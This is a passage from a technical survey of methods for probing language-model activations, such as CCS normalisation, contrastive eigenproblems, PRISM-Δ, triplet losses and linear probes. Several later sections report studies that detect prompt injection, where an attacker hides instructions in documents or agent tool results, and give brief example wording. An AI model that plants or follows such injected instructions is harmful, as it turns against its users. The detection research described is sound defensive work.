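Laurito and colleagues address this problem with cluster normalisation, which averages the two states in each pair and clusters the averages. It then normalises the "Yes" and "No" states separately within each cluster. If the clusters match the added words, this subtracts f + Δⱼ and leaves only ±t. They tested the method on film reviews in Mistral-7B, with 50 probes per setting. The mean accuracy of CCS rose from 53% to 77%. The accuracy of a simpler method, which takes the top principal component of the differences, rose from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression with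 labels reached 94%.

The added words were an easy test, since each one appears in half the prompts and tends to form its own cluster. Clustering on averages is also risky because averaging removes ±t but leaves the sentiment of the review. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, the same answer would be true for every review in a cluster, and normalisation would remove the truth signal with everything else that was constant. In a further experiment, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce one of the failures that Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Plain CCS did well on all three models they tried, so it doesn't always pick up the distractor instead of the truth.

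### Truth probes as an eigenproblem

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined what each part of the CCS loss does. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the confidence loss reached 81% to 100% accuracy, while those trained with only the consistency loss reached 60% to 70%. Preventing the trivial 0.5 answer in other ways did not help, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent that answer.

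Along a direction where nothing varies, both coordinates are close to zero and both probabilities are close to 0.5, so the probabilities add up to about one even though the direction carries no information. A better test is whether the two coordinates cancel relative to their size. The confidence loss only approximates this test, and it has been found to pull the probe towards high-variance directions, even when the target is weak.

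Schouten and Bloem therefore compare covariances directly. Let D be the matrix with the pair differences h⁺ − h⁻ as rows, and let X be the matrix with all the individual states as rows, after centring. They take the top eigenvectors of DᵀD − XᵀX. This is contrastive PCA with α = 1, with the differences as target data and the individual states as background, using sums instead of averages. Expanding the product shows what it rewards:

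vᵀ(DᵀD − XᵀX)v = −2 Σ (vᵀh⁺ᵢ)(vᵀh⁻ᵢ).

The sum is positive when the members of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides of zero. Their ratio version solves DᵀDv = λXᵀXv, where λ runs from 0, when both members always have the same coordinate, to 2, when the coordinates are exact opposites. Neither version needs a random starting point.

The table compares accuracies in percent. The "differences only" method uses the top principal component of the pair differences, with no background matrix. The states come from either the answer word or the full stop after it.

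| Dataset and token | CCS, worst run | CCS, median | CCS, best run | Differences only | DᵀD − XᵀX | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
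| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?), answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

The first three rows are the clearest evidence here for using a second covariance matrix. On the same pairs, subtracting XᵀX raised accuracy from near chance to over 90%. In the last two rows, the new methods are no better than a typical CCS run, but their eigenvalues help explain why CCS is unreliable there. When the pairs differ in only one property, one eigenvalue should stand out. One did for the Amazon reviews, but the eigenvalues for SNLI were spread out and COPA had two prominent ones.

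Schouten and Bloem read the COPA examples with the most extreme coordinates along the top eigenvector and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, the options after "The host served dinner to his guests" were "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious". The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly above the best CCS run. The truth signal was therefore present but weaker than the sentiment confound in the pairs. Someone still has to work out which eigenvector represents truth, and Schouten and Bloem needed labels to confirm it.

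The same calculation can be set up to find several properties. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and stacked the differences between all six pairs of versions. On held-out statements, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated right countries from wrong ones regardless of negation, and the third separated negated statements from affirmative ones. Four versions allow three independent contrasts, and each contrast had its own direction, perpendicular to the other two.

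This approach always returns one direction for both reading and steering, since using sums of pairs instead of differences gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order. This is a limitation because, as the two-dimensional example showed, the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which that property changes the state.

Negated pairs also differ by an extra word, and a probe might detect the word instead of its meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested this in 16 models by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs of harmful and safe statements. The CCS-based scores got worse in models that had represented the original pairs consistently, which suggests that those probes depended on more than the presence of an extra token.

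### PRISM-Δ

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar subtraction to cross-covariance matrices, which describe how two sets of vectors vary together. The method is used for prompt highlighting, making a model give more weight to a passage the user has marked. It edits the vectors inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head computes a key for every token, which determines how much attention other tokens give it, and a value, the information it passes on.

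To find the relevant directions, they run 100 synthetic passages through the model under three conditions: alone, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. For one head, the resulting keys form the rows of matrices H, H⁺ and H⁻. They compute

Ω_Δ = Hᵀ(H⁺ − H⁻)/N = Ω⁺ − Ω⁻, where Ω⁺ = HᵀH⁺/N and Ω⁻ = HᵀH⁻/N,

and take its top left singular vectors as the columns of U. These are the directions in the neutral keys that best predict how the keys change between the two questions. If a direction u has the same cross-covariance with both conditions, so that (Ω⁺)ᵀu = (Ω⁻)ᵀu, then Ω_Δᵀu = 0 and the direction drops out, however large its variance. When a user marks a passage, the method changes each of its keys k to

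k + g·s·UUᵀk,

where g is a gain and s is a weight that is larger for heads whose keys change more between the two questions. A smooth function called softplus sets this weight, so weaker heads contribute less but are not switched off. A second version also edits the values.

A direction common to every neutral key can survive the subtraction, because Ge and colleagues do not centre the matrices. Suppose the neutral keys share an offset m and the keys change by d̄ on average between the two questions. Then Ω_Δ contains the term m d̄ᵀ, whose left singular vector points along m.

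Across five models and four benchmarks, at least one version of PRISM-Δ matched or beat the best existing method in 19 of 20 combinations. The exception was Gemma3-12B on Bias in Bios, where putting asterisks around the biography worked better. One test placed the answer at seven positions among 30 passages and steered only the middle passages. Qwen3-4B answered on average 45.5% of these questions correctly without steering, 49.1% with SEKA, the strongest earlier method, and 51.4% with PRISM-Δ. On Bias in Bios, with the biographies highlighted, Qwen3-4B identified professions with 79.8% accuracy without steering, 90.9% with SEKA and 92.4% with PRISM-Δ. PRISM-Δ also reduced fluency about half as much as SEKA did.

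An experiment on Bias in Bios separated the effect of the subtraction from that of the head weights. The alternative to subtraction is to decompose Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ separately.

| Directions | Head weights | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decompositions | Equal | 91.44% | 88.50% |
| Decomposition of the difference | Equal | 91.42% | 88.22% |
| Separate decompositions | Softplus | 91.52% | 88.90% |
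| Decomposition of the difference | Softplus | 92.38% | 89.62% |

The subtraction did not improve accuracy with equal weights, but with softplus weights it added 0.86 points in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Accuracy varied by only 0.05 to 0.15 points across subsets of the data used to build the projections, so the gain is probably real, though small compared with the total improvement of about 13 points over the unsteered models. Ge and colleagues report that the directions from Ω_Δ were nearly unrelated across heads, whereas those from Ω⁺ were often similar. They interpret this as evidence that each head has its own target directions, but noisy estimates would also look unrelated.

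## Training a projection with a contrastive loss

Researchers train a contrastive projection by gradient descent on examples they have labelled with the target, whereas the covariance methods find their directions by solving an eigenvalue problem once.

### The map and the two losses

The researcher runs each labelled text through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and keeps one hidden state h per text, such as the state at the last token. A map f turns h into a vector, usually with fewer dimensions. The map can be linear, f(h) = Mh, or a small MLP. Training adjusts the weights of f to reduce a loss that measures how well the outputs are arranged. To label a new text, the researcher applies f to its hidden state and uses the nearest-neighbour rule on the outputs for the labelled examples.

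The triplet loss compares an anchor a with a positive p, which has the same target label, and a negative n, which has a different one. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, write it as

L = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m),

where the margin m is a positive constant. A triplet contributes nothing once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least m in squared distance. Many triplets soon reach that point, so researchers often search for hard triplets, in which the negative is still closer than the positive.

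The supervised contrastive loss compares each anchor with every other example in a training batch. Let fᵢ be the output for example i, scaled to length 1. The similarities become probabilities,

qᵢₖ = exp(fᵢ·fₖ/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(fᵢ·fⱼ/τ),

and if P(i) is the set of other examples with the same target label as i, the loss for i is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{k∈P(i)} log qᵢₖ.

The temperature τ controls how much the examples closest to the anchor dominate. At τ = 0.1, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the anchor gets about 55 times the probability of one at 0.5. The derivative of Lᵢ with respect to the similarity fᵢ·fₖ is qᵢₖ/τ for a negative, so training pushes hardest on the negatives most similar to the anchor. When content dominates the states, these negatives are the texts on the anchor's topic, if the batch contains any.

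For a linear map, the triplet loss is closely related to contrastive PCA. Let S₊ be the average of (a − p)(a − p)ᵀ over the triplets, and S₋ the average of (a − n)(a − n)ᵀ. While every triplet still violates its margin, the average loss is

tr[M(S₊ − S₋)Mᵀ] + m,

and training lowers it by stretching the map along the top eigenvectors of S₋ − S₊. This is contrastive PCA with α = 1, applied to differences between pairs. Later in training only the remaining violations count, and the result departs from that solution. But S₊ and S₋ depend entirely on which pairs the researcher chose.

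### How the choice of pairs suppresses content

In the emotion example used earlier for SPLINCE, h = 3zu + yw + noise, where the topic z and the emotion y each equal ±1 and agree in 80% of texts. A difference in topic adds 36 to the squared distance between two states, and a difference in emotion adds 4. A triplet penalises the topic coordinate if only the negative has the same topic as the anchor, and rewards it if only the positive does. In all other triplets, topic cancels because it adds the same amount to both distances.

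| How the triplets are drawn | Penalise topic | Reward topic | Average effect of topic on the loss before the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16% | 52% | −13 |
| At random, from data in which topic and emotion are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Negative shares the anchor's topic, positive at random | 32% | 0% | +12 |
| Negative shares the anchor's topic, positive has the other topic | 100% | 0% | +36 |

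A negative number means that stretching the topic coordinate lowers the loss. The corresponding number for emotion is always −4. With random triplets, stretching topic therefore lowers the loss about three times as much at first as stretching emotion. The 16% of triplets that penalise topic eventually push the map towards emotion, since it can satisfy them only that way, but this pressure is weak and gets weaker with more topics. With 100 equally common topics unrelated to emotion, a random negative shares the anchor's topic only 1% of the time. In the last row, relying on topic always raises the loss.

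In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) used Reddit posts to test how the choice of negatives affects an encoder trained to capture writing style. They assumed that posts by the same author share a style. They kept 210,000 pairs of anchors and positives fixed and changed only the negative, which came from another author in the same conversation, in the same subreddit (a forum on one subject) or anywhere. They retrained a whole language model, RoBERTa, rather than a small projection on fixed activations, but the choice of pairs should have a similar effect.

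The encoder trained on random negatives picked out the author's other post 77% of the time when the alternative was a random post, but only 59% of the time when the alternative came from the same conversation. Guessing would score 50%, so most of the encoder's advantage over guessing came from topic. The encoder trained on same-conversation negatives scored 70% against random posts and 68% against posts from the same conversation.

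Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether each encoder gave more weight to style or to content. For example, given an informal sentence, the encoder had to match it with an informal sentence on another subject instead of a formal paraphrase. The original RoBERTa chose style 5% of the time. After triplet training, this rose to 24% with random negatives, 32% with same-subreddit negatives and 42% with same-conversation negatives. The best encoder still chose content more often than style overall, though on formality alone it chose style 69% of the time. One likely reason for the overall preference is that training controlled for content only in the negatives, as in the third row of the table. In the same-conversation training set, 27% of the positives came from the anchor's own conversation.

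Patel and colleagues also controlled the positives. For each of 40 style features, such as active voice, they had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases in which only one text has the feature. A positive has the anchor's style but different content. Half the negatives paraphrase the anchor, and the other half have different content, so that the encoder also learns to separate texts that are not paraphrases.

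On five style features, weighted equally, this encoder chose style over content 31% of the time, compared with 22% for the encoder from Wegmann and colleagues. However, this encoder's training data covered those five features. When Patel and colleagues removed them from the training data, the rate fell to 22%, and it fell to 18% when they also removed related features. The matched pairs gave an advantage only for properties they illustrated.

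### The same labels as a classifier

A learned contrastive projection is trained with the target labels, so it is as supervised as an ordinary classifier. Unlike the classifier, it is trained on distances instead of class probabilities, and its output is read from neighbours instead of a decision boundary. Choosing pairs by topic also requires topic labels, or a substitute such as conversation membership. A comparison with a probe is fair only if the probe's training examples were chosen as carefully as the pairs.

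Because the contrastive objective trains the map to distinguish matching pairs of examples from non-matching ones, the map can also work for labels absent from training. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, notes that author encoders can therefore compare authors who were not in the training data. This advantage matters less when the researcher has a fixed list of emotions or reasoning modes.

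Nearest neighbours can also become useful without a contrastive loss. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states from conversations in which three chat models took on 30 personas. They trained a logistic regression to identify the persona, then compared the states within the subspace spanned by the ten leading right singular vectors of its weight matrix. The table gives AUROC averaged over the personas.

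| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, full state | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Nearest neighbours, top ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Nearest neighbours, ten directions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| The probe itself | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |

Using the ten supervised directions closed roughly 60% to 70% of the performance gap between nearest neighbours and the probe. Nearest neighbours performed worse with ten principal components than with the full state. In a test on the sentiment of single sentences, where nearest neighbours already came close to the probe, the supervised directions barely helped or made results worse. The persona results come from held-out conversations, but these covered the same combinations of persona and topic as the training conversations, so the results don't show how well the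 directions transfer to new topics.

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) directly compared a triplet-trained map with a linear probe for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to divert a model from the user's task. They recorded the last token's hidden states after the model had read only the task, and again after it had also read the document. Their linear probe is a logistic regression on the difference between the two. This paired differencing cancels much of what the task contributes.

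Abdelnabi and colleagues' triplet network uses the model's states for the task alone as the anchor. The positive example is the states for the task with a clean document, and the negative example is the states for the task with a document that contains an injected instruction. The network combines states from several layers into a vector with 1,024 coordinates, and it flags a document when adding it to the task moves this vector more than a threshold distance from the anchor's. They tested both methods on kinds of attack that were absent from training. The table shows the range of AUROC across the layers they tried, except layer 0 for the linear probe, which did much worse there.

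| Model | Linear probe, one layer | Triplet network, several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.984–0.999 | 0.932–0.994 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.955–0.994 | 0.961–0.987 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.995–0.999 | 0.930–0.983 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.993–0.998 | 0.982–0.993 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.933–0.994 | 0.833–0.987 |

The linear probe at its best layer beat the best triplet network in every model, even though its input included less of the model's state. The margins were small, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated method. The triplet network's performance also depended more on the choice of layers than the probe's did in every model except Llama-3 8B.

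Such scores depend on the choice of clean examples. In a harder test, Abdelnabi and colleagues rewrote the injected questions as a natural part of clean documents, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" At layer 7 of Phi-3 3.8B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.577, compared with 0.997 on the main test. At layer 15 it was still 0.989. The layer 7 probe therefore seems to have detected questions more than instructions to the model.

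*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) applies the idea of matched negatives to probes for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Negatives for these probes usually come from other points in an attacked conversation. On the usual test, a classifier given only seven numbers about position and text length, and no hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

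Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negative examples to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They kept the same classifier, a logistic regression. Across six models, the median false alarm rate fell from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes. When they added only clean twins, the classifier still flagged 89% of look-alikes, so each kind of negative example mainly removed the confound it matched.

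This result is evidence that most of the suppression of content comes from the choice of examples, not the contrastive loss. However, in applications absent from training, the new probe detected only 58% of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

### Separate subspaces for separate properties

A researcher who cares about several properties can train one map to put each in its own group of coordinates. An early version comes from Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They started from the structural probe, a linear map B trained so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The singular value decomposition B = UDVᵀ simplifies the distance to

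‖B(h − h′)‖² = ‖DVᵀ(h − h′)‖²,

because U only rotates the output. The same is true of any linear contrastive map read by Euclidean distance. Vᵀ selects perpendicular directions and D stretches or shrinks each one. If every entry of D is 0 or 1, the distances are the same as after an orthogonal projection.

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one V for all properties, with a separate D for each. To keep the columns of V close to perpendicular and of length 1, they added a penalty proportional to

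‖VᵀV − I‖²_F + ‖VVᵀ − I‖²_F,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In BERT's larger version, which has 1,024 dimensions, a word's depth in the grammatical tree used 62 dimensions. Its depth in WordNet, a hierarchy of meanings from general to specific, used 20 others, with no overlap. The constraint did not force this separation, since nothing prevented two properties from using the same dimension. Grammatical depth and position in the sentence shared ten. The lack of overlap is therefore evidence about how BERT represents grammar and word meaning.

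Cox and Barker (2026), in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, combined separate subspaces with a supervised contrastive loss to distinguish who is speaking from what the person says. A speech generator produced recordings of 32 voices each saying the same 256 sentences. A small MLP mapped the average state of each recording to 768 coordinates, half for content and half for the speaker, each with its own contrastive loss.

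Each training batch was a grid of 16 speakers and 32 sentences. In the speaker half, every recording had 31 positives, all with different sentences, and 15 negatives with the same sentence. The loss therefore penalised any use of the sentence to identify the speaker. Cox and Barker also added a penalty on overlap between the halves,

‖Z_cᵀZ_s‖²_F,

where the rows of Z_c and Z_s are the content and speaker outputs for a batch. This pushes the average product of every content coordinate with every speaker coordinate towards zero. It does not rule out nonlinear overlap. If x has a standard normal distribution, x and x² − 1 have an average product of zero, even though x determines x² − 1 completely.

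Cox and Barker also trained separate maps for content and for the speaker, to see whether learning the halves together helped. They measured the percentage of errors in deciding whether two real recordings had the same speaker (guessing would give 50%) and the percentage accuracy in recognising spoken keywords.

| Test | Map | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker errors, speaker half (lower is better) | None | 45.5 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
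| | Speaker only | 37.3 | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| | Joint | 36.8 | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Keyword accuracy, content half (higher is better) | None | 81.2 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| | Content only | 46.6 | 90.7 | 93.8 |
| | Joint | 46.8 | 89.7 | 93.0 |
| Keyword accuracy, speaker half (lower means less leakage) | Speaker only | 34.1 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| | Joint | 40.3 | 85.1 | 84.9 |

Contrastive training made speakers much easier to recognise, even though it used only synthetic speech. Joint training brought no consistent further improvement, and the speaker half leaked more content than the map trained for the speaker alone. Cox and Barker did not test joint training without the overlap penalty, so the leakage could come from a weak penalty or from the hidden layer that the two halves share.

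After training, the content half was also worse for recognising keywords than the original states. Cox and Barker suggest that this is because matching whole sentences does not favour information about single words. Training with a contrastive loss can discard part of the target information if matching the training pairs doesn't require that part.

### Few examples and many dimensions

Clean clusters among the training examples are no evidence of a target signal, because a flexible map can produce them from meaningless labels. As with the regression inside LEACE, a linear map can usually fit any labels exactly when there are no more texts than dimensions. It can then send all the training examples with the same label to a single point, as long as the output space has room for the points. If these are far enough apart, the triplet loss is zero and the silhouette score is 1, even if the researcher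 assigned the labels at random. In Llama 3.2 3B, this can happen with up to 3,072 texts. An MLP, such as the one in the LessWrong experiment on five reasoning modes, is even more flexible.

The number of triplets can make a dataset seem larger than it is. A researcher can form more than four million triplets from 300 texts in five equal classes, but they contain only 300 different states. Patel and colleagues formed about 320,000 triplets from 3,600 pairs of sentences. Reusing texts in more triplets does not add new topics or new examples of the target.

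*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) describes a system that adds memory to Qwen3-4B without changing its weights. One component had to turn a stored fact into a vector that would make the model produce the right answer. A trained MLP succeeded on all 68 training facts but on none of eight new ones. Using the model's own output vectors for the answer tokens required no training and succeeded on seven of the eight new facts.

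In the other example, the hidden states for relation words such as "wife" and "brother" had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, because three directions held 86% of the variance across these words. Wind trained a projection to make the similarities match those between the words' input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. This loss is not contrastive and uses no target labels, but like a contrastive loss, it is meant to make a weak distinction measurable by cosine similarity.

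The average similarity fell to 0.09, the same as for the input embeddings. That value was the training target, so reaching it on the training words doesn't show that the projection works on other words. Wind also reports that classifying relations improved from 50% to 99.7% with the projections, and describes the 50% as chance. But Wind lists 17 relations for this classifier, so chance would be about 6% if they were equally common, and the classifier must already have been able to tell some relations apart using the original states. On a benchmark of 132 test cases, the complete system identified the relation correctly in only 47.3% of facts.

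Constraints on the map can reduce memorisation. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained their probes on randomly generated trees, which a probe can fit only by memorising them or by learning a few general properties of trees. For tree depth, the correlation with the random training labels was 0.21 for the ordinary structural probe and 0.14 for the one with an orthogonality penalty. On real grammatical trees, the two probes performed almost equally well on new sentences.

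## What supervised probes do with the same activations

The methods above all identify content or target directions explicitly, or train a map to favour some directions over others. A linear probe trained on the original hidden states can often remove content without either step, because with target labels and enough examples, its weight vector becomes nearly perpendicular to the strong content directions.

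### How a linear probe removes content

Suppose that, within each target class, the states have noise of variance σ² in every direction and content of variance λ along a unit vector u. The within-class covariance is then S_w = σ²I + λuuᵀ, and the weight vector that LDA uses is v = S_w⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. The inverse is

(σ²I + λuuᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/σ²)[I − (λ/(σ² + λ))uuᵀ],

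as multiplying the two matrices confirms. The weight vector is therefore

v = (1/σ²)[δ − (λ/(σ² + λ))(uᵀδ)u].

As λ grows, λ/(σ² + λ) approaches 1, so v approaches (1/σ²)Pδ, where P = I − uuᵀ is the orthogonal projection that removes u. For finite λ, the probe keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of the content in δ. In the first worked example, where content has a standard deviation of 10 and noise has 0.2, that fraction is 0.04%.

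Differences among texts with the same target label show how content affects the activations, so no content labels are needed. With enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. In that case, deleting u first doesn't improve the probe.

### Too few examples

The derivation assumes that S_w is known. Suppose instead that a researcher has to estimate it in 1,000 dimensions. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, content along u has a standard deviation of 50, and the class means are 2 apart in a direction perpendicular to u. The best possible accuracy is 84%. The table gives the approximate accuracy on new states.

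| Examples, both classes together | LDA | Difference of means | Difference of means, u deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Undefined | 51% | 66% |
| 1,100 | 59% | 52% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 72% | 53% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 55% | 83% |

LDA would be just as accurate if the activations contained ten times as much content, because rescaling a direction doesn't change LDA's predictions. It loses accuracy because it must estimate about 500,000 variances and covariances, and deleting one direction barely reduces that number. The difference of means doesn't need these estimates, but chance differences in content between the classes make it inaccurate unless the content direction u is deleted.

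A penalty on the weights combines the two approaches. In LDA, this is equivalent to adding a constant γ to the variance in every direction, which makes v more like the difference of means. The fraction of content that remains rises to (σ² + γ)/(σ² + γ + λ). With 2,000 examples and γ = 20, accuracy is about 78%, almost as high as with u deleted, without identifying u. This works because the content variance, 2,500, is far larger than γ. If the content variance were 20, about half of the content would remain. Explicit deletion is therefore most useful to a penalised probe when examples are few and the content is only moderately strong.

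### Hallucination detection

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared several of these options on real hidden states. They ran factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained probes to distinguish the factual answers from the hallucinated ones. The table gives AUROC averaged over the nine model-dataset combinations.

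| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| LDA with a regularised covariance estimate | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then logistic regression with a penalty | 0.790 |

Each of the first four methods reads a single direction, so the gains come from choosing a better direction, not from using more dimensions. Accounting for within-class covariance closed 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the best probe. Whitening hurt performance because it gives every direction the same variance, so the penalty no longer discourages reliance on directions that contained little except noise.

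Lee and colleagues also deleted δ, and AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that a mean shift dominates the signal, but deleting δ makes the class means equal, so by the theorem on linear erasure it would reduce a linear probe to about chance on any dataset.

On one dataset, TruthfulQA, they also tested methods that first reduce the states to five dimensions. Partial least squares, which chooses directions by their covariance with the label, reached 0.926, compared with 0.795 for ordinary principal components and 0.699 for generalised contrastive PCA. Contrastive PCA relies on differences in covariance between the two classes, and it had little difference to detect because the variances along the leading directions were nearly the same in both.

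As the calculation above suggests, the better method depended on the number of examples. Partial least squares with three directions did better than logistic regression on the full state with 200 examples or fewer, and worse with 500 or more. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 training texts per concept in two Gemma 2 models and ranks the difference of means among the best methods for detecting a concept. Its probes trained on every token, but tokens from the same text are far from independent.

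### Content that predicts the label

A larger sample doesn't help when content and target are correlated in training but not in later use, because content does help predict the target in the training data. In the earlier emotion example, h = 3zu + yw + noise, and topic z and emotion y agree in 80% of texts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.4, the LDA weights are 0.37 along u and 0.50 along w. Since h contains topic at three times the strength of emotion, topic then moves the score more than twice as much as emotion does.

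| Texts tested | LDA | Coordinate along w |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 78% | 69% |
| Topic unrelated to emotion | 61% | 69% |
| Only the unusual pairings | 31% | 69% |

Ordinary cross-validation uses the training mix, so it would favour LDA. The limit derived above doesn't protect the probe here, because it depends on how much content varies within each class. The within-class variance is 9 × (1 − 0.6²) = 5.76, not much more than the noise variance of 4. If topic and emotion always agree, it falls to zero, and no training method could tell them apart using these labels alone.

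In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) ran 200 mathematics problems, as examples of reasoning, and 200 trivia questions, as examples of factual recall, through Qwen3-0.6B. The two sets had similar length distributions. A logistic probe and the difference of means both separated them with an AUROC of 1.00. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.991, so the perfect scores are almost no evidence that the model represents reasoning as such.

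Lee and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between datasets. The differences of means from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA covering different question categories. In Mistral-7B, probes adapted to a new dataset with 500 of its examples averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset. Lee and colleagues argue that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. However, the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and writing style, so their high similarity doesn't rule out a dataset artefact. In a small trial on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a direction from the prepared answers scored 0.477 on answers the model had written itself, no better than guessing.

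Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained linear probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injected instruction. Training used 8 combinations of task environment, attack and system prompt, and the strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. On that test, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, without explicitly removing content. These figures are slightly optimistic because they chose each model's layer by its score on the same test.

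Probes trained on fewer examples again did worse on new combinations. With 256 examples, the probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909, compared with about 0.975 for the full training set. Accuracy on the training examples rose much faster than accuracy on new combinations, and Dong and colleagues use the gap to measure reliance on shortcuts.

This measure can't detect a shortcut that works equally well in every environment. Position and text length may be such a shortcut, since they were nearly enough to solve the similar task in Kale and Vishwanath's experiment. Many of Dong and colleagues' negative examples also come from other points in attacked conversations, so testing in new task environments may not be enough to reveal this confound.

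### Probe weights and differences of means

If a probe removes content, its weights point in a different direction from the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how much the two directions differ in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Logistic probes predicted whether the copied state led to the correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen across 25 tasks.

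They compared each probe's weight vector v with its activation pattern, Cv, where C is the covariance matrix of the states. The pattern shows how the states change as the probe's output changes. Each probe had five versions, trained on overlapping sets of questions. The last two rows use the least similar pair.

| Median cosine similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
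| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Two versions of the weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Two versions of the difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row follows almost directly from the algebra. With two equally common classes, C = S_w + ¼δδᵀ. LDA weights satisfy S_w v = δ, so

Cv = δ + ¼δ(δᵀv),

which points along δ. A well-fitted linear probe should therefore have a pattern close to the difference of means, whatever its weights look like.

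The cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.23 with the target direction in the second row mean that the real probes put most of their weight on cancelling other variation. In the two-dimensional example, where content and target had a dot product of 0.3, the best weights still had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the target direction. The instability in the third row need not affect accuracy, because very different weights can give similar predictions if they differ mainly along directions where the states barely vary, but it does make the weights a poor description of what the model represents.

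Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their steering directions from means, but they didn't try steering with the weights. Lee and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-7B. Moving states along the difference of means changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 5.8 percentage points over the range of steering strengths. When they moved states along the logistic weights, accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%, well within the range for random directions.

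Both directions may change with further training. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. New probes still reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the average cosine similarity between old and new directions was 0.45 for both the weights and the difference of means. Nabi did not train the second model, so the two models may differ in other ways.

### Random forests

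Each decision tree in a random forest repeatedly splits its training examples in two, according to whether a single coordinate exceeds a threshold. At each split, the training algorithm usually considers about √d of the d coordinates, chosen at random, and picks the coordinate and threshold that best separate the labels.

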